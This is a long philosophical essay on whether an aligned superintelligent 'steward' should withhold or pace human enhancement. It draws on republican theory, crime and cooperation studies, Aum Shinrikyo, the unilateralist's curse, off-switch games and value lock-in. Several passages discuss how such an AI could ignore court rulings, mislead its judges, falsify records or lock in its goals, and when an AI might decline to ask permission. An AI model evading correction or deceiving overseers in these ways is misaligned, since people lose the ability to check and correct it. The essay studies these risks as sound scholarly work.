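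The biggest difference between God and a steward is that God is good by Luck's definition, whereas people would have to find out whether a steward was good. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo, who opposes handing over control, asks how they could ever establish that. It would be especially hard for unenhanced people to do so.

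Sparrow's and Luck's positions are close. Luck accepts that a friendly AI would reduce our freedom, and Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets. They disagree about how much would have to be at stake to justify that loss of freedom.

### Domination by enhanced people

A supporter of restrictions can also appeal to Pettit's theory, because Pettit worries about private masters as well as the state. The first greatly enhanced people could become such masters. If 1,000 people thought ten times faster than everyone else, they might soon control most companies, courts and laboratories without committing a crime. Everyone else would then depend on their goodwill.

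Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, describes how this could happen even if the enhanced people were decent. He reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that people's abilities determine what they can achieve together. Cognitively enhanced people could run projects that ordinary people would spoil by joining, so the enhanced would have a legitimate interest in keeping others out. If those projects produced most of society's wealth, there would in effect be two classes of citizen. Sparrow thinks morally enhanced people would have a similar reason to keep to themselves, since people who can rely on each other need to do less to detect and punish cheats.

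Enhanced people might also claim a right to govern. Plato wanted elite Guardians to rule because they would best understand the public interest. Sparrow thinks the modern version of this claim would be most compelling if made by people with both moral and cognitive enhancement. He also expects some rulers to claim a moral superiority they do not have, which others would find hard to disprove.

One defence of democracy is that majorities tend to be right, but whether they would be right more often than a small group of enhanced people depends partly on whether voters decide independently. Suppose 10,001 ordinary voters each have a 52% chance of being right and decide independently. Their majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. A council of nine enhanced people who are each right 90% of the time, and who also decide independently, will do slightly worse, with a correct majority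 about 99.9% of the time. But if all the voters follow one newspaper that is right 52% of the time, their majority will also be right only 52% of the time. Sparrow notes that voters in large democracies rely on a limited range of media. The council's members might share mistakes too, particularly if they had all received the same treatment from the same steward.

The danger is greatest if only a few people are enhanced, so it is a better argument for a rule of equal access than for a general refusal. A republican could accept a public law that nobody may have a tenfold gain until everyone can. But such a law would need an enforcer, and a steward powerful enough to hold back every enhanced person would itself dominate everyone.

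Pettit's theory allows for degrees of domination, so we can compare the two cases. A steward's power would reach everyone and almost every choice. Enhanced people might have less power individually and might check each other, but they would also have human ambitions and grudges. Many people would prefer a single benevolent master to a thousand ambitious ones. The theory also provides no way to decide how much risk of death is worth accepting for freedom. With 80 would-be destroyers and the weaker defence in the earlier example, the yearly risk of catastrophe was 55%, and few people would accept that to avoid having a master.

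### Could people contest a refusal?

A related dispute became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*,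 found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought support for a handover was a reasonable inference from his writing. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) includes among his proposed guardrails the ability of people to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

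The ability to step in is close to what Pettit requires. For enhancement, it might mean a published rule about who can be refused and why, and a hearing before judges the steward did not choose, who have the power to order the enhancement. A refusal under these conditions could resemble an ordinary legal restriction, such as the denial of a firearms licence.

The difficulty is enforcing a ruling against the steward. A human government usually obeys its courts partly because it depends on police officers, soldiers and clerks, who might stop cooperating if it disobeyed. A steward that did its work with robots would not depend on anyone. It might obey every ruling for a century, but only because it chose to, just as Pettit's master could choose to obey rulings in a slave's favor.

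Designers might try to build the steward so that it could not disregard the court's rulings. This would partly answer Sparrow's worry about fixed goals, because the judges could change their rulings as people's interests changed. Sparrow also doubts whether a system with hardwired limits on its desires could be a genuine agent. Luck replies that a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet is still an agent. A bigger problem is that an obedient steward could still mislead the judges, since it would know far more than they did about the danger and would often be the only witness able to explain it.

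A right to replace the steward would be a stronger check if people could use it against the steward's will. Ordinary states offer a rough model, since a government can overpower any small group but would struggle against most of its population. In a simplified case, power depends only on resources, the steward holds one third of them, and 8 billion people share the rest equally. The steward would then have about 50 million times as much power as the 80 would-be destroyers combined and 4,000 times as much as a movement of a million people, but only as much as half of humanity. It could therefore stop the destroyers, but a majority could still remove it.

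Power also depends on skill, organisation and control of the hardware, so an equal share of resources might not be enough. The steward could use its lead to prevent a majority from forming. Above all, people would need enhancement to turn their resources into ability. Without it, they might still be helpless against the steward even if they owned two thirds of the Solar System.

People therefore cannot have a real right to replace a steward that permanently withholds enhancement. They could have that right under a steward that only paces enhancement, if the final stage made a majority strong enough to remove it. Until then, they would still depend on the steward's willingness to continue, and no court could force it to finish.

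## Whether more intelligent people are more dangerous

A steward that withholds enhancement predicts that enhanced people would be dangerous, while one that grants it freely expects to be able to contain them. Both predictions depend partly on whether greater intelligence makes people more inclined to harm each other. Nobody has studied a person with a tenfold gain in intelligence, but researchers have compared the crimes, cooperation and personalities of more and less intelligent people for about a century. Their results are mostly reassuring about the average person, but less so about the few people who plan mass killing, who are the main worry of those who defend withholding.

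### Violent crime

More intelligent men are much less likely to have a violent conviction. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the scores of 700,514 Swedish men on a military intelligence test, taken at about 18, to their convictions up to 2009. The test placed each man in one of nine bands, with 5 as the average. Among men with brothers in the data, those without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with one averaged 3.8. For men with full brothers, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points.

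The conviction rate fell as test scores rose, right up to the top of the scale. A rough calculation from the published regression for full brothers gives about 21% in the lowest band, 6% in the middle band and 1% in the top band, which holds roughly the top 4% of scorers.

Poverty or bad parenting might cause both low scores and violence, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers. In 119,195 pairs of full brothers, the link between ability and conviction was about half as strong as among unrelated men. If this comparison captured the true effect of intelligence, moving a man from the middle band to the top one would cut his chance of a violent conviction from 5.7% to about 2.4%. The true effect could be larger, because test errors weaken the measured link more among brothers than among unrelated men. It could also be smaller, because brothers differ in impulsiveness too, and impulsive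 men may both score worse and get into more fights.

Convictions are also an imperfect measure of violence. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. This probably explains some of the gap, but to explain all of it, courts would have to convict men in the top band at only a sixth of the rate for equally violent men in the middle band. Other researchers have found the same link in self-reported crimes. If more able offenders do evade conviction more often, that is itself a problem for a steward, because enhancement might cause a similar loss of accountability on a larger scale.

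The pattern may change at the very top of the range. *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) compared the self-reported offences of 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 people with an average of 115.4. Quartz reports that the first group had a penchant for breaking the law, that most of its members came from a society for people with very high IQs, and that a few were prisoners. People who join such a society and then answer a survey about their crimes may differ from other highly intelligent people, or may be more willing to confess. Offenders in general score about 8 points below average (Oleson and Chappell, 2012, *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*), so a reversal at the top would be surprising, and establishing one would require a sample that was not self-selected.

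### Cooperation

Avoiding violence is a low standard, so a steward would also want to know whether enhanced people would keep agreements. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this in experiments with 792 people, mostly university students. In the main experiment, they split the students by intelligence test score, without telling them, and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other.

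In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. Each game had a 25% chance of ending after every round, so games lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, each player met a new partner.

Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring one. Much of the difference arose because low scorers were more likely to defect on a partner who had just cooperated with them, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them far more afterward. High scorers punished defectors at least as readily as low scorers did.

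When Proto and colleagues raised the chance of the game ending after each round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session, so the high scorers were not simply nicer.

The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose a player can either always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. In the longer games, two players who both use the second strategy earn an average of 192 points each (4 × 48). A player who always defects against such a partner earns 125 (50 + 3 × 25). Against a partner who always defects, a player earns 87 with the cooperative strategy and 100 by defecting. A player can therefore expect to earn more with the cooperative strategy if they think more than about 16% of partners will use it too. In the shorter games, the threshold is about 38%, so cooperating requires much more trust.

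Intelligence seems to help people cooperate when they expect to need each other again. Most enhanced people under a steward would probably expect this, since they would go on trading and living with others. The experiment is much less reassuring about someone who plans a single attack and no further dealings with others.

Cooperation may also depend on whether people know who is more intelligent. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a later paper by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a second game, where players gained by coordinating but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, at least when the two outcomes were not very unequal.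 If ordinary differences in IQ among students have this effect, a visible tenfold difference in intelligence could have a larger one. This is a reason to enhance people together rather than let a small group stay far ahead for decades.

### Malevolent traits

Psychopathic traits are slightly less common among more intelligent people. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies with 46,784 participants and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Intelligence accounts for about half of one percent of the differences between people in psychopathy. Results varied a lot between studies, and there was no significant relationship in men alone.

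Psychopathy is a mixture of traits, and intelligence relates to them in different ways:

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 |
| Impulsive and antisocial behaviour | −0.09 |
| Charm, grandiosity and manipulation | +0.14 |
| Boldness | +0.15 |

*Executive functions in psychopathy*, another meta-analysis, found a similar division. People with impulsive and antisocial traits did worse on tests of planning and self-control, while bold people showed no deficit and sometimes did better. Clever people therefore have a little more of the charm and nerve that would help them conspire, but a little less of the coldness that might make them want to. The data Stanek and Ones (2023) compiled for *Intelligence-Personality Relations* are also mixed. Compassion correlates at +0.26 with one measure of mental ability in a sample of more than 350,000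 people, but aggression and manipulativeness hardly correlate with that measure.

Such small correlations make little difference near the average, but they can matter at the extremes. If intelligence and psychopathy both follow a bell curve with a correlation of −0.07 between them, someone with an IQ of 145 has about a 1 in 1,550 chance of being among the most psychopathic 1 in 740 people, roughly half the usual chance. For charm and manipulation, where the correlation is +0.14, the same person's chance of being in the top 1 in 740 is about 1 in 220, more than three times the usual chance. These estimates assume that the correlations are as strong among very unusual people as among everyone else, and few studies include enough such people to check.

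### Educated terrorists

Most violence that leads to a conviction is unplanned or poorly planned. Terrorism is closer to the threat an aligned AI would guard against, and terrorists tend to be better educated than the people around them. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who died in the 1980s and early 1990s with Lebanese people of similar age. About 47% of the fighters had secondary or higher education, compared with 38% of the population, and a slightly smaller share of the fighters had grown up poor.

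In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog (2016) found that nearly half the members of violent Islamist groups whose degree subject they could trace had studied engineering, several times the proportion among students in their home countries. They found little sign that the groups had sought out engineers to make bombs. They put more weight on thwarted ambition, since engineers were not overrepresented among militants from Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs. They also think that some engineers like order and clear answers, which draws them to rigid ideologies. Engineers are also common on the violent far right, but rare on the violent far left.

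Education is a rough measure of intelligence, and neither study shows that schooling makes anyone violent. Groups may turn away less capable volunteers, which would make their members better educated than the people who wanted to join. That would be worrying in a different way, because it would mean the groups find ability useful. Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, found that Palestinian groups gave older and better educated bombers more important targets. Those bombers failed less often and killed more people when they succeeded.

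The evidence on crime is compatible with the evidence on terrorism. A man who starts a fight outside a bar usually gains nothing from it, and a more intelligent man may see this before he starts one. A terrorist believes that the killing serves a purpose, so thinking more clearly about consequences will not stop him unless it also changes that belief.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Skilled people in the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo sought mass death. The group's members included an organic chemist, a graduate student in virology and a heart surgeon. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war, and members set out to make weapons for it. In June 1994 they released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and sending thousands to hospital.

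The group had hoped to kill far more people. Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members for their report *Aum Shinrikyo*, and describe a biological programme that failed completely. Members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from vehicles, with no known victims. In 1993 they spread anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had used an animal vaccine strain that cannot cause the usual disease. Their chemical programme went better because they had a capable chemist. But they had destroyed much of their sarin and its ingredients after a newspaper reported traces of the gas near their compound. For the subway attack, they hurriedly made an impure batch and released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips.

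Police work did little to limit the group before 1995. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators suspected an innocent local man whose wife was among the victims. Fear of a raid did hinder the group by making it rush, but secrecy hindered it more. Asahara gave the work to people he trusted, who were not always the most capable, and they could not ask outside experts for advice.

Enhancement would remove some of these obstacles. A far better microbiologist would not have used a vaccine strain, and a person who could make loyal copies of themselves would not have to choose between loyal helpers and skilled ones. Others would remain, because cultures would still take time to grow, and large-scale production would still need equipment and tend to leave traces. Judging from Aum's case, a steward should probably worry most about enhancement that replaces a whole team of specialists, and monitoring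 materials and facilities could do a lot to protect people even from clever attackers.

### Power and selfishness

Enhancement would also give people power over others, which might change how they behave regardless of their intelligence. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, argue that power mostly strengthens the character a person already has. They asked 102 students to write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool, which would run out if the group took too much. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about power, students who saw being moral as less central to their identity took about 7.5, while those who saw it as more central took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern.

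This would be useful to a steward if it were reliable, but the experiment was small, with subgroups of perhaps 25 people. Brief laboratory exercises meant to make people feel powerful also have a poor replication record. The best-known example is "power posing", or adopting expansive postures. The original study had 42 participants and reported changes in hormones and risk-taking. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and found neither change, although participants said they felt more powerful.

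Experiments that give people real power are more convincing. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015), some participants divided money between themselves and their followers. In a sample of 478 people, leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In a second sample of 240, honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

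If that result holds outside the laboratory, a character test given before enhancement would be less informative than one given some years after. The result also applies to people who advise the steward or help run it. It is weak evidence about the steward itself, since an AI's response to power would depend on how people had built and trained it.

### Beyond the human range

These findings are hard to extend to greatly enhanced people, partly because an IQ score is a rank. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more of any ability than average. So no IQ score corresponds to thinking ten times faster.

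Extended to an IQ of, say, 200, well beyond what the military test could measure, the Swedish regression predicts that about 2 men in 100,000 would have a violent conviction. Even this very optimistic forecast would leave nearly 80,000 violent offenders among 4 billion men. But there is no good reason to trust it, because several things that link intelligence to good behaviour today might no longer do so after enhancement.

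- **Common causes.** A stable home may make a child both cleverer and gentler. An implant that made an adult cleverer would not give them a different childhood.
- **Incentives.** Intelligent people tend to do well at school and get good jobs, so they have more to lose by breaking the law. Someone who could support themselves without anyone's help would lose less.
- **Equals.** Everyone in the data lived among people of roughly similar ability, including police officers who could usually work out what they had done.

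These changes could also make enhanced people safer. Someone who wanted for nothing would have fewer reasons to steal or fight, and a much better understanding of other people might increase sympathy for them. Extrapolation could therefore be wrong in either direction. A gain of 20 IQ points for everyone would stay mostly within the range that researchers have studied, so the reassuring data apply to it fairly well. They apply much less to a tenfold gain, and hardly at all to an uploaded person with a hundred copies.

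### Would more intelligence make advanced AI safer?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to increase human intelligence, wrote two posts on whether widely available gains of 30 to 50 IQ points would lower or raise the risk that people build a misaligned AI that kills everyone. He tries to argue both sides, but he believes the gains would lower the risk and says he does not accept many of the opposing arguments he lists.

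*HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) argues that such gains would help. It uses the reversal test, which asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. If neither raising nor lowering intelligence would reduce it, the present level must be exactly the best one, which seems unlikely. Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Surgery requires far more knowledge than stabbing someone, so extra intelligence should help surgeons more than attackers. If everyone gains, the moral majority also gets better at restraining the few who break its rules. More intelligent AI researchers might recognise the danger of their own work, and a society with plenty of everything would have less reason to gamble on AI.

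*HIA and X-risk part 2* makes the opposing case, which is mainly about speed. Research that depends on hard ideas would accelerate more than regulation, which depends on persuading people and takes time however clever they are. Work on making AI more capable might also gain more than work on aligning it, because capabilities work is easier to divide among many people and to test. The first people to enhance their intelligence might be unusually reckless, and society might struggle to understand them, detect their lies or punish them. Benson-Tilsen compares a person who becomes more capable without becoming wiser to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

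In the comments, one reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and observed that almost none of them work on AI risk. The reader concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that such judgement probably needs both high intelligence and other, rarer traits, so raising intelligence would still help people who have those traits.

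Many of these arguments concern a race to build aligned AI before misaligned AI. Once an aligned steward exists, that race is over, and it no longer matters much which kind of research enhanced people would speed up. They might still try to build a rival, but the steward could watch for that. A steward could also provide abundance without enhancing anyone.

The reversal test applies with more force here. A steward that refuses to raise anyone's intelligence for security reasons should be able to explain why it does not lower everyone's by 20 points. Its best answer, which Benson-Tilsen includes among the opposing arguments, is that courts, police and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction would disrupt them. But institutions can adapt again, so this answer supports pacing better than permanent refusal.

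The comparison with surgery also holds, though less strongly than it seems to. Good outcomes do need more ideas than bad ones, but a steward would already have most of those ideas, so making humans more intelligent might add little to defence while still adding a lot to attack. The moral majority argument holds only if enhancement reaches nearly everyone at about the same time. The worry about capability without wisdom applies in full because it does not depend on AI.

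### Rare attackers and average rates

The Swedish study, though very large for psychology, is far too small to provide evidence about people who want to destroy civilisation. If there is 1 such person in 100 million, as in the earlier example of 80 would-be destroyers, a sample of 700,514 men would contain 0.007 of them on average. Even at one in a million, it would probably contain none or one. No survey, experiment or personality test could measure how intelligence affects a group that small.

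The data can rule out the cruder claim that intelligence generally makes people violent. They also give a rough idea of how much better motives would reduce the danger. Suppose, generously, that raising everyone's intelligence cut the number of would-be destroyers by the same factor as the rate of violent convictions in the brother comparison, which fell from 5.7% to 2.4%. The 80 would-be destroyers would fall to about 33. Enhancement would then make the world safer if it less than doubled each remaining attacker's chance of success, and more dangerous if it tripled that chance.

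That chance depends on the balance between attack and defence, which personality studies don't address. Aum's history is more relevant because it reveals specific obstacles, and a steward could test which of them an enhanced team would overcome. The steward could compare how a team of enhanced volunteers and an ordinary team do in the mock attacks described earlier. If the enhanced team did no better against the steward's defences, the case for withholding would be much weaker, even without new evidence about how many people want to attempt an attack.

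## Whether enhanced people who remove a safeguard are attacking or correcting it

A mock attack can show whether enhanced people are able to defeat a safeguard, but not whether they would be wrong to do so. Suppose the steward screens every order for synthetic DNA and an enhanced biologist shuts the screening down. This would look like an attack to the steward whether the biologist was right or wrong. If the screening was all that stopped someone from making a deadly virus, she has endangered billions of people. But if the steward was also using it to block a harmless treatment, because it was mistaken about what is good for people, she may have saved many lives.

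### Four ways to remove a safeguard

The most drastic way to remove a safeguard would be to build a rival superintelligence, because the steward might then be unable to enforce any of its other safeguards. A well-meaning builder could still get the rival's goals wrong, and if the rival were stronger than the steward, nobody could switch it off. Even if the steward is flawed, building a rival would replace a flaw people could study with untested goals. That is hard to defend as a correction, though it might be justified if the steward were already doing terrible harm.

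Disabling the steward's monitoring is less drastic, since the steward can usually switch it on again. The danger depends mainly on how long the monitoring is off. If only the monitoring was holding back the 80 would-be destroyers, a week without it would carry a risk of about 1.5%, compared with 55% for a year. The risk would be much higher if some of them had been preparing for the chance. Someone might have a good reason to switch the monitoring off, such as to stop it from recording private conversations, but doing so would put other people's lives at risk.

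An enhanced person might instead discover that the steward's values are mistaken. She might show, for example, that it cares about people's comfort but gives no weight to achievement, and has been steering them away from difficult work. Her discovery would not by itself remove the safeguard, though it could lead other people to act, as any criticism of a government could.

Finally, an enhanced person might join a majority that wants to replace the steward. On the republican view, people are free partly because they have the power to do this together. The majority could still be wrong, and its size would be poor evidence that it was right if a few hundred brilliant persuaders had created it.

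One person acting in secret could build a rival or disable the monitoring, and the argument for restriction is mostly about those two cases.

### Why one removal could be enough

Removing a safeguard can be irreversible. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) quote the philosopher William MacAskill's point that people who preserve something can change their minds later, but if they let it be destroyed, they cannot get it back. People can remove an unnecessary safeguard later, but they may not survive to restore one that was preventing extinction.

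One person can also be enough to remove a safeguard, however many others decide against it. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem with groups in which any member can act alone. Such a group acts too often, even if nobody in it is selfish or malicious, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

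In their model, each person estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose removing a safeguard would do net harm, and the typical error in people's estimates is as large as that harm. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking removal would help. Enhancement should make people's estimates more accurate, so the table also shows the effect of smaller errors.

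| People who could act alone | Chance of a wrongful removal with ordinary errors | With errors half as large | With errors a quarter as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 3% |

Much better judgement protects a small group but not a whole population. Even with the smallest errors in the table, about 250,000 of 8 billion people would wrongly favour removing the safeguard.

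In the model, people judge independently and ignore one another, but someone who understood the problem would take everyone else's restraint as evidence against acting. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Under that rule, an enhanced person could argue for removing a safeguard but would leave the decision to the group.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that some lone dissenters seem, in hindsight, to have been right, but reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than failed ones. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Ellsberg gave the public information and let others decide what to do about the war, whereas releasing a rival superintelligence might leave others no say in what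 happens next.

### The steward can be wrong too

A steward's makers would have the moral blind spots of their own time. Persson and Savulescu note that if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent, we would still have slavery. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, complains that people who propose moral principles for an AI never ask what will happen if they chose the wrong ones. He wanted an AI's design to include an escape hatch, and the AI to start having taken no irreversible steps.

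A way to remove a safeguard is useful only if people can tell when to use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses this problem with a simple game. An AI's goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure whether an action would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always judges correctly, the AI never does worse by letting them decide, and it does better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. If the human makes mistakes, letting them decide can be worse than acting at once.

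As an invented example, suppose a policy has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 5 on average (9 − 4). A perfect judge who could stop the policy would raise the average to 9, and one who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 7.7. But a judge who is right only 60% of the time would lower it to 3.8. With these figures, the steward should defer only to people who are right more than about 69% of the time.

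Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. Ordinary people might be just as unable to judge a steward's proposal if it is very complicated. But a toddler's judgement improves with age, and enhancement could improve people's judgement too. A steward that refuses enhancement because people have poor judgement therefore preserves its reason for ignoring them.

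The steward also has to be unsure of its own values. If it were certain of them, it would see no benefit in deferring to anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this result to several other models of imperfect human reasoning.

A steward might try to get the benefit of enhanced critics without creating any. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. If it predicted that these enhanced people would object to a rule, it would change the rule now. This could catch many mistakes, but it would be much less useful if the mistake lay in how the steward makes such predictions, because the steward would be using the same faulty method to look for it. Real enhanced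 people could raise objections that the steward had failed to predict.

### Value lock-in

If nobody can correct the steward, its mistakes could last as long as it does. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how a dominant world power could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The power would give an AI the goal and the means to enforce the constitution, and store copies of the AI in several places. It would also periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. An aligned steward would have good security reasons to take the same precautions against sabotage and drift, but those precautions would preserve its mistakes equally well.

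Lock-in can also begin with a short delay. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. Withholding enhancement could work the same way. If the steward keeps improving while people do not, people will be even less able to challenge the refusal at the next review. This weakens the argument that people can always remove an unnecessary safeguard later, because they may no longer be able to.

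Enhancement carries its own risk of lock-in. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, and thinks a religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt. If enhanced zealots did this and then replaced the steward, the new regime could be harder to correct than the old one.

Persson and Savulescu discuss lock-in in a reply to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They agree that values can lock in, and that the future would look brighter if longtermist values did. But they think this is unlikely to happen worldwide while people remain biased towards themselves, those close to them and the near future. They therefore repeat their call for moral enhancement, and add that people may also need cognitive enhancement to better predict the consequences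 of their actions.

Persson and Savulescu's reply concerns values that spread by persuasion. A steward could impose its values without convincing anyone, so human partiality is no protection against that kind of lock-in. Partiality is still a reason to be wary of majorities. Voters might want to replace a good steward because it spends so much on protecting people who will live in 500 years, and greater intelligence alone might not make those voters less partial. But Persson and Savulescu propose enhancing people as the remedy, so their argument does not support refusing enhancement forever.

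MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" is that people have to lock in a few values, such as tolerance of different views, to avoid locking in all of them. Persson and Savulescu warn that tolerance may let in movements that would end it. A steward could respond by making only one rule permanent, that nobody, including the steward, may take away other people's ability to revise the rest. That rule would forbid a takeover by zealots, and it would also forbid withholding enhancement permanently if people need it to revise anything important.

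### Comparing the losses

We can compare the two dangers using invented values. Suppose that removing a safeguard would cause a loss of 100, and that without restriction there is either a 1% or a 5% chance that enhanced people would remove it. Restriction then prevents an expected loss of 1 or 5. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the steward has a serious error causing a loss of 40, and that enhanced people would have a 50% chance of correcting it. Refusing to enhance them forgoes an expected benefit of 2 (0.10 × 0.50 × 40).

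With a 1% chance of disastrous removal, restriction does more harm than good. With a 5% chance, it is clearly worthwhile. The two sides balance at 2%, but that figure depends on how likely the steward is to be wrong and how much its error would cost:

| Chance that the steward has a serious error | Break-even chance of disastrous removal if the error costs 40 | Break-even chance if the error costs 100 |
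|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 30% | 6% | 15% |

The right-hand column might apply to an error that became permanent, so the risk of lock-in can reverse the answer even if enhanced people are fairly dangerous.

Nobody could tell a 1% chance of a unique disaster from a 5% chance by waiting to see whether it happened. The steward's own estimate might also be biased, because a steward with mistaken values would probably count correcting them as a disaster.

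The two probabilities are also linked. A steward far more capable than people could stop most attempts to remove a safeguard, but people would have trouble finding its errors. People close enough to its level to check its reasoning would also be better able to defeat it. The link is not exact, since checking an argument is often easier than devising one. A steward could weaken the link further by giving some people the ability to investigate it but not the means to act against it.

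### Auditors without power to act

The steward could enhance a few auditors to examine its values, plans and records. They would report what they found but have no access to laboratories, weapons or the steward's controls. Suppose this arrangement cut the chance of disastrous removal to 0.2% and left a 40% chance of correcting an error. The expected loss would be 0.6, with 0.2 from removal and 0.4 from missed corrections. That is less than the loss of 2 from refusing all enhancement, or the loss of 1 or 5 from unrestricted enhancement.

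One auditor's report of a serious error would not justify replacing the steward. Suppose an auditor would report such an error in 90% of cases where there is one and in 10% of cases where there is none. If people initially think there is a 10% chance that the steward has a serious error, a report should raise that only to 50%. An enhanced person who acted alone on the report, even sincerely, would be as likely to attack a good steward as to correct a bad one. If a second auditor independently agreed, the probability would rise to 90%, and a third independent agreement would raise it to almost 99%. The auditors should therefore work separately, and the steward should not choose them all or enhance them all by the same method.

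Auditors would need information as well as intelligence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the game in which the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't. In one example, an AI must delete files from a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system it is, and only the AI knows which one its code suits. If the AI always asks permission, the best possible average score is 1. If it asks only about new-style code, which could crash an old computer, and runs old-style code without asking, the average is 1.75. So an AI that wants exactly what the user wants may still have a reason not to ask.

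Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human a little more information can make the AI defer less often. But if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without loss. The steward would therefore do best to give auditors its complete records, though perhaps only enhanced people could absorb them. The model assumes the human and the AI have the same aims. A steward with other aims could falsify its records, so auditors should also have sources of information it does not control.

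The steward could keep auditors from using what they learn to cause harm by having them work in isolation and send out only their findings. Yudkowsky considers an extreme version, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome of an AI's plans before it becomes irrevocable and returns a single bit, yes or no. One bit is too little to smuggle out a weapon design, but it is also too little to explain a flaw. The judge might also reject a good future because it was strange. Yudkowsky expects something about any future, however good, to horrify us, much as the year 2000 would have shocked people from 1800. Longer reports would help with both problems, but they would give a dishonest auditor more room to manipulate the readers.

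Isolation would also in effect imprison the auditors, and they would still be enhanced when they came out. They could agree beforehand to serve a fixed term and give up the enhancement at the end. An uploaded person could send a copy instead, but deleting the copy afterwards might amount to killing someone.

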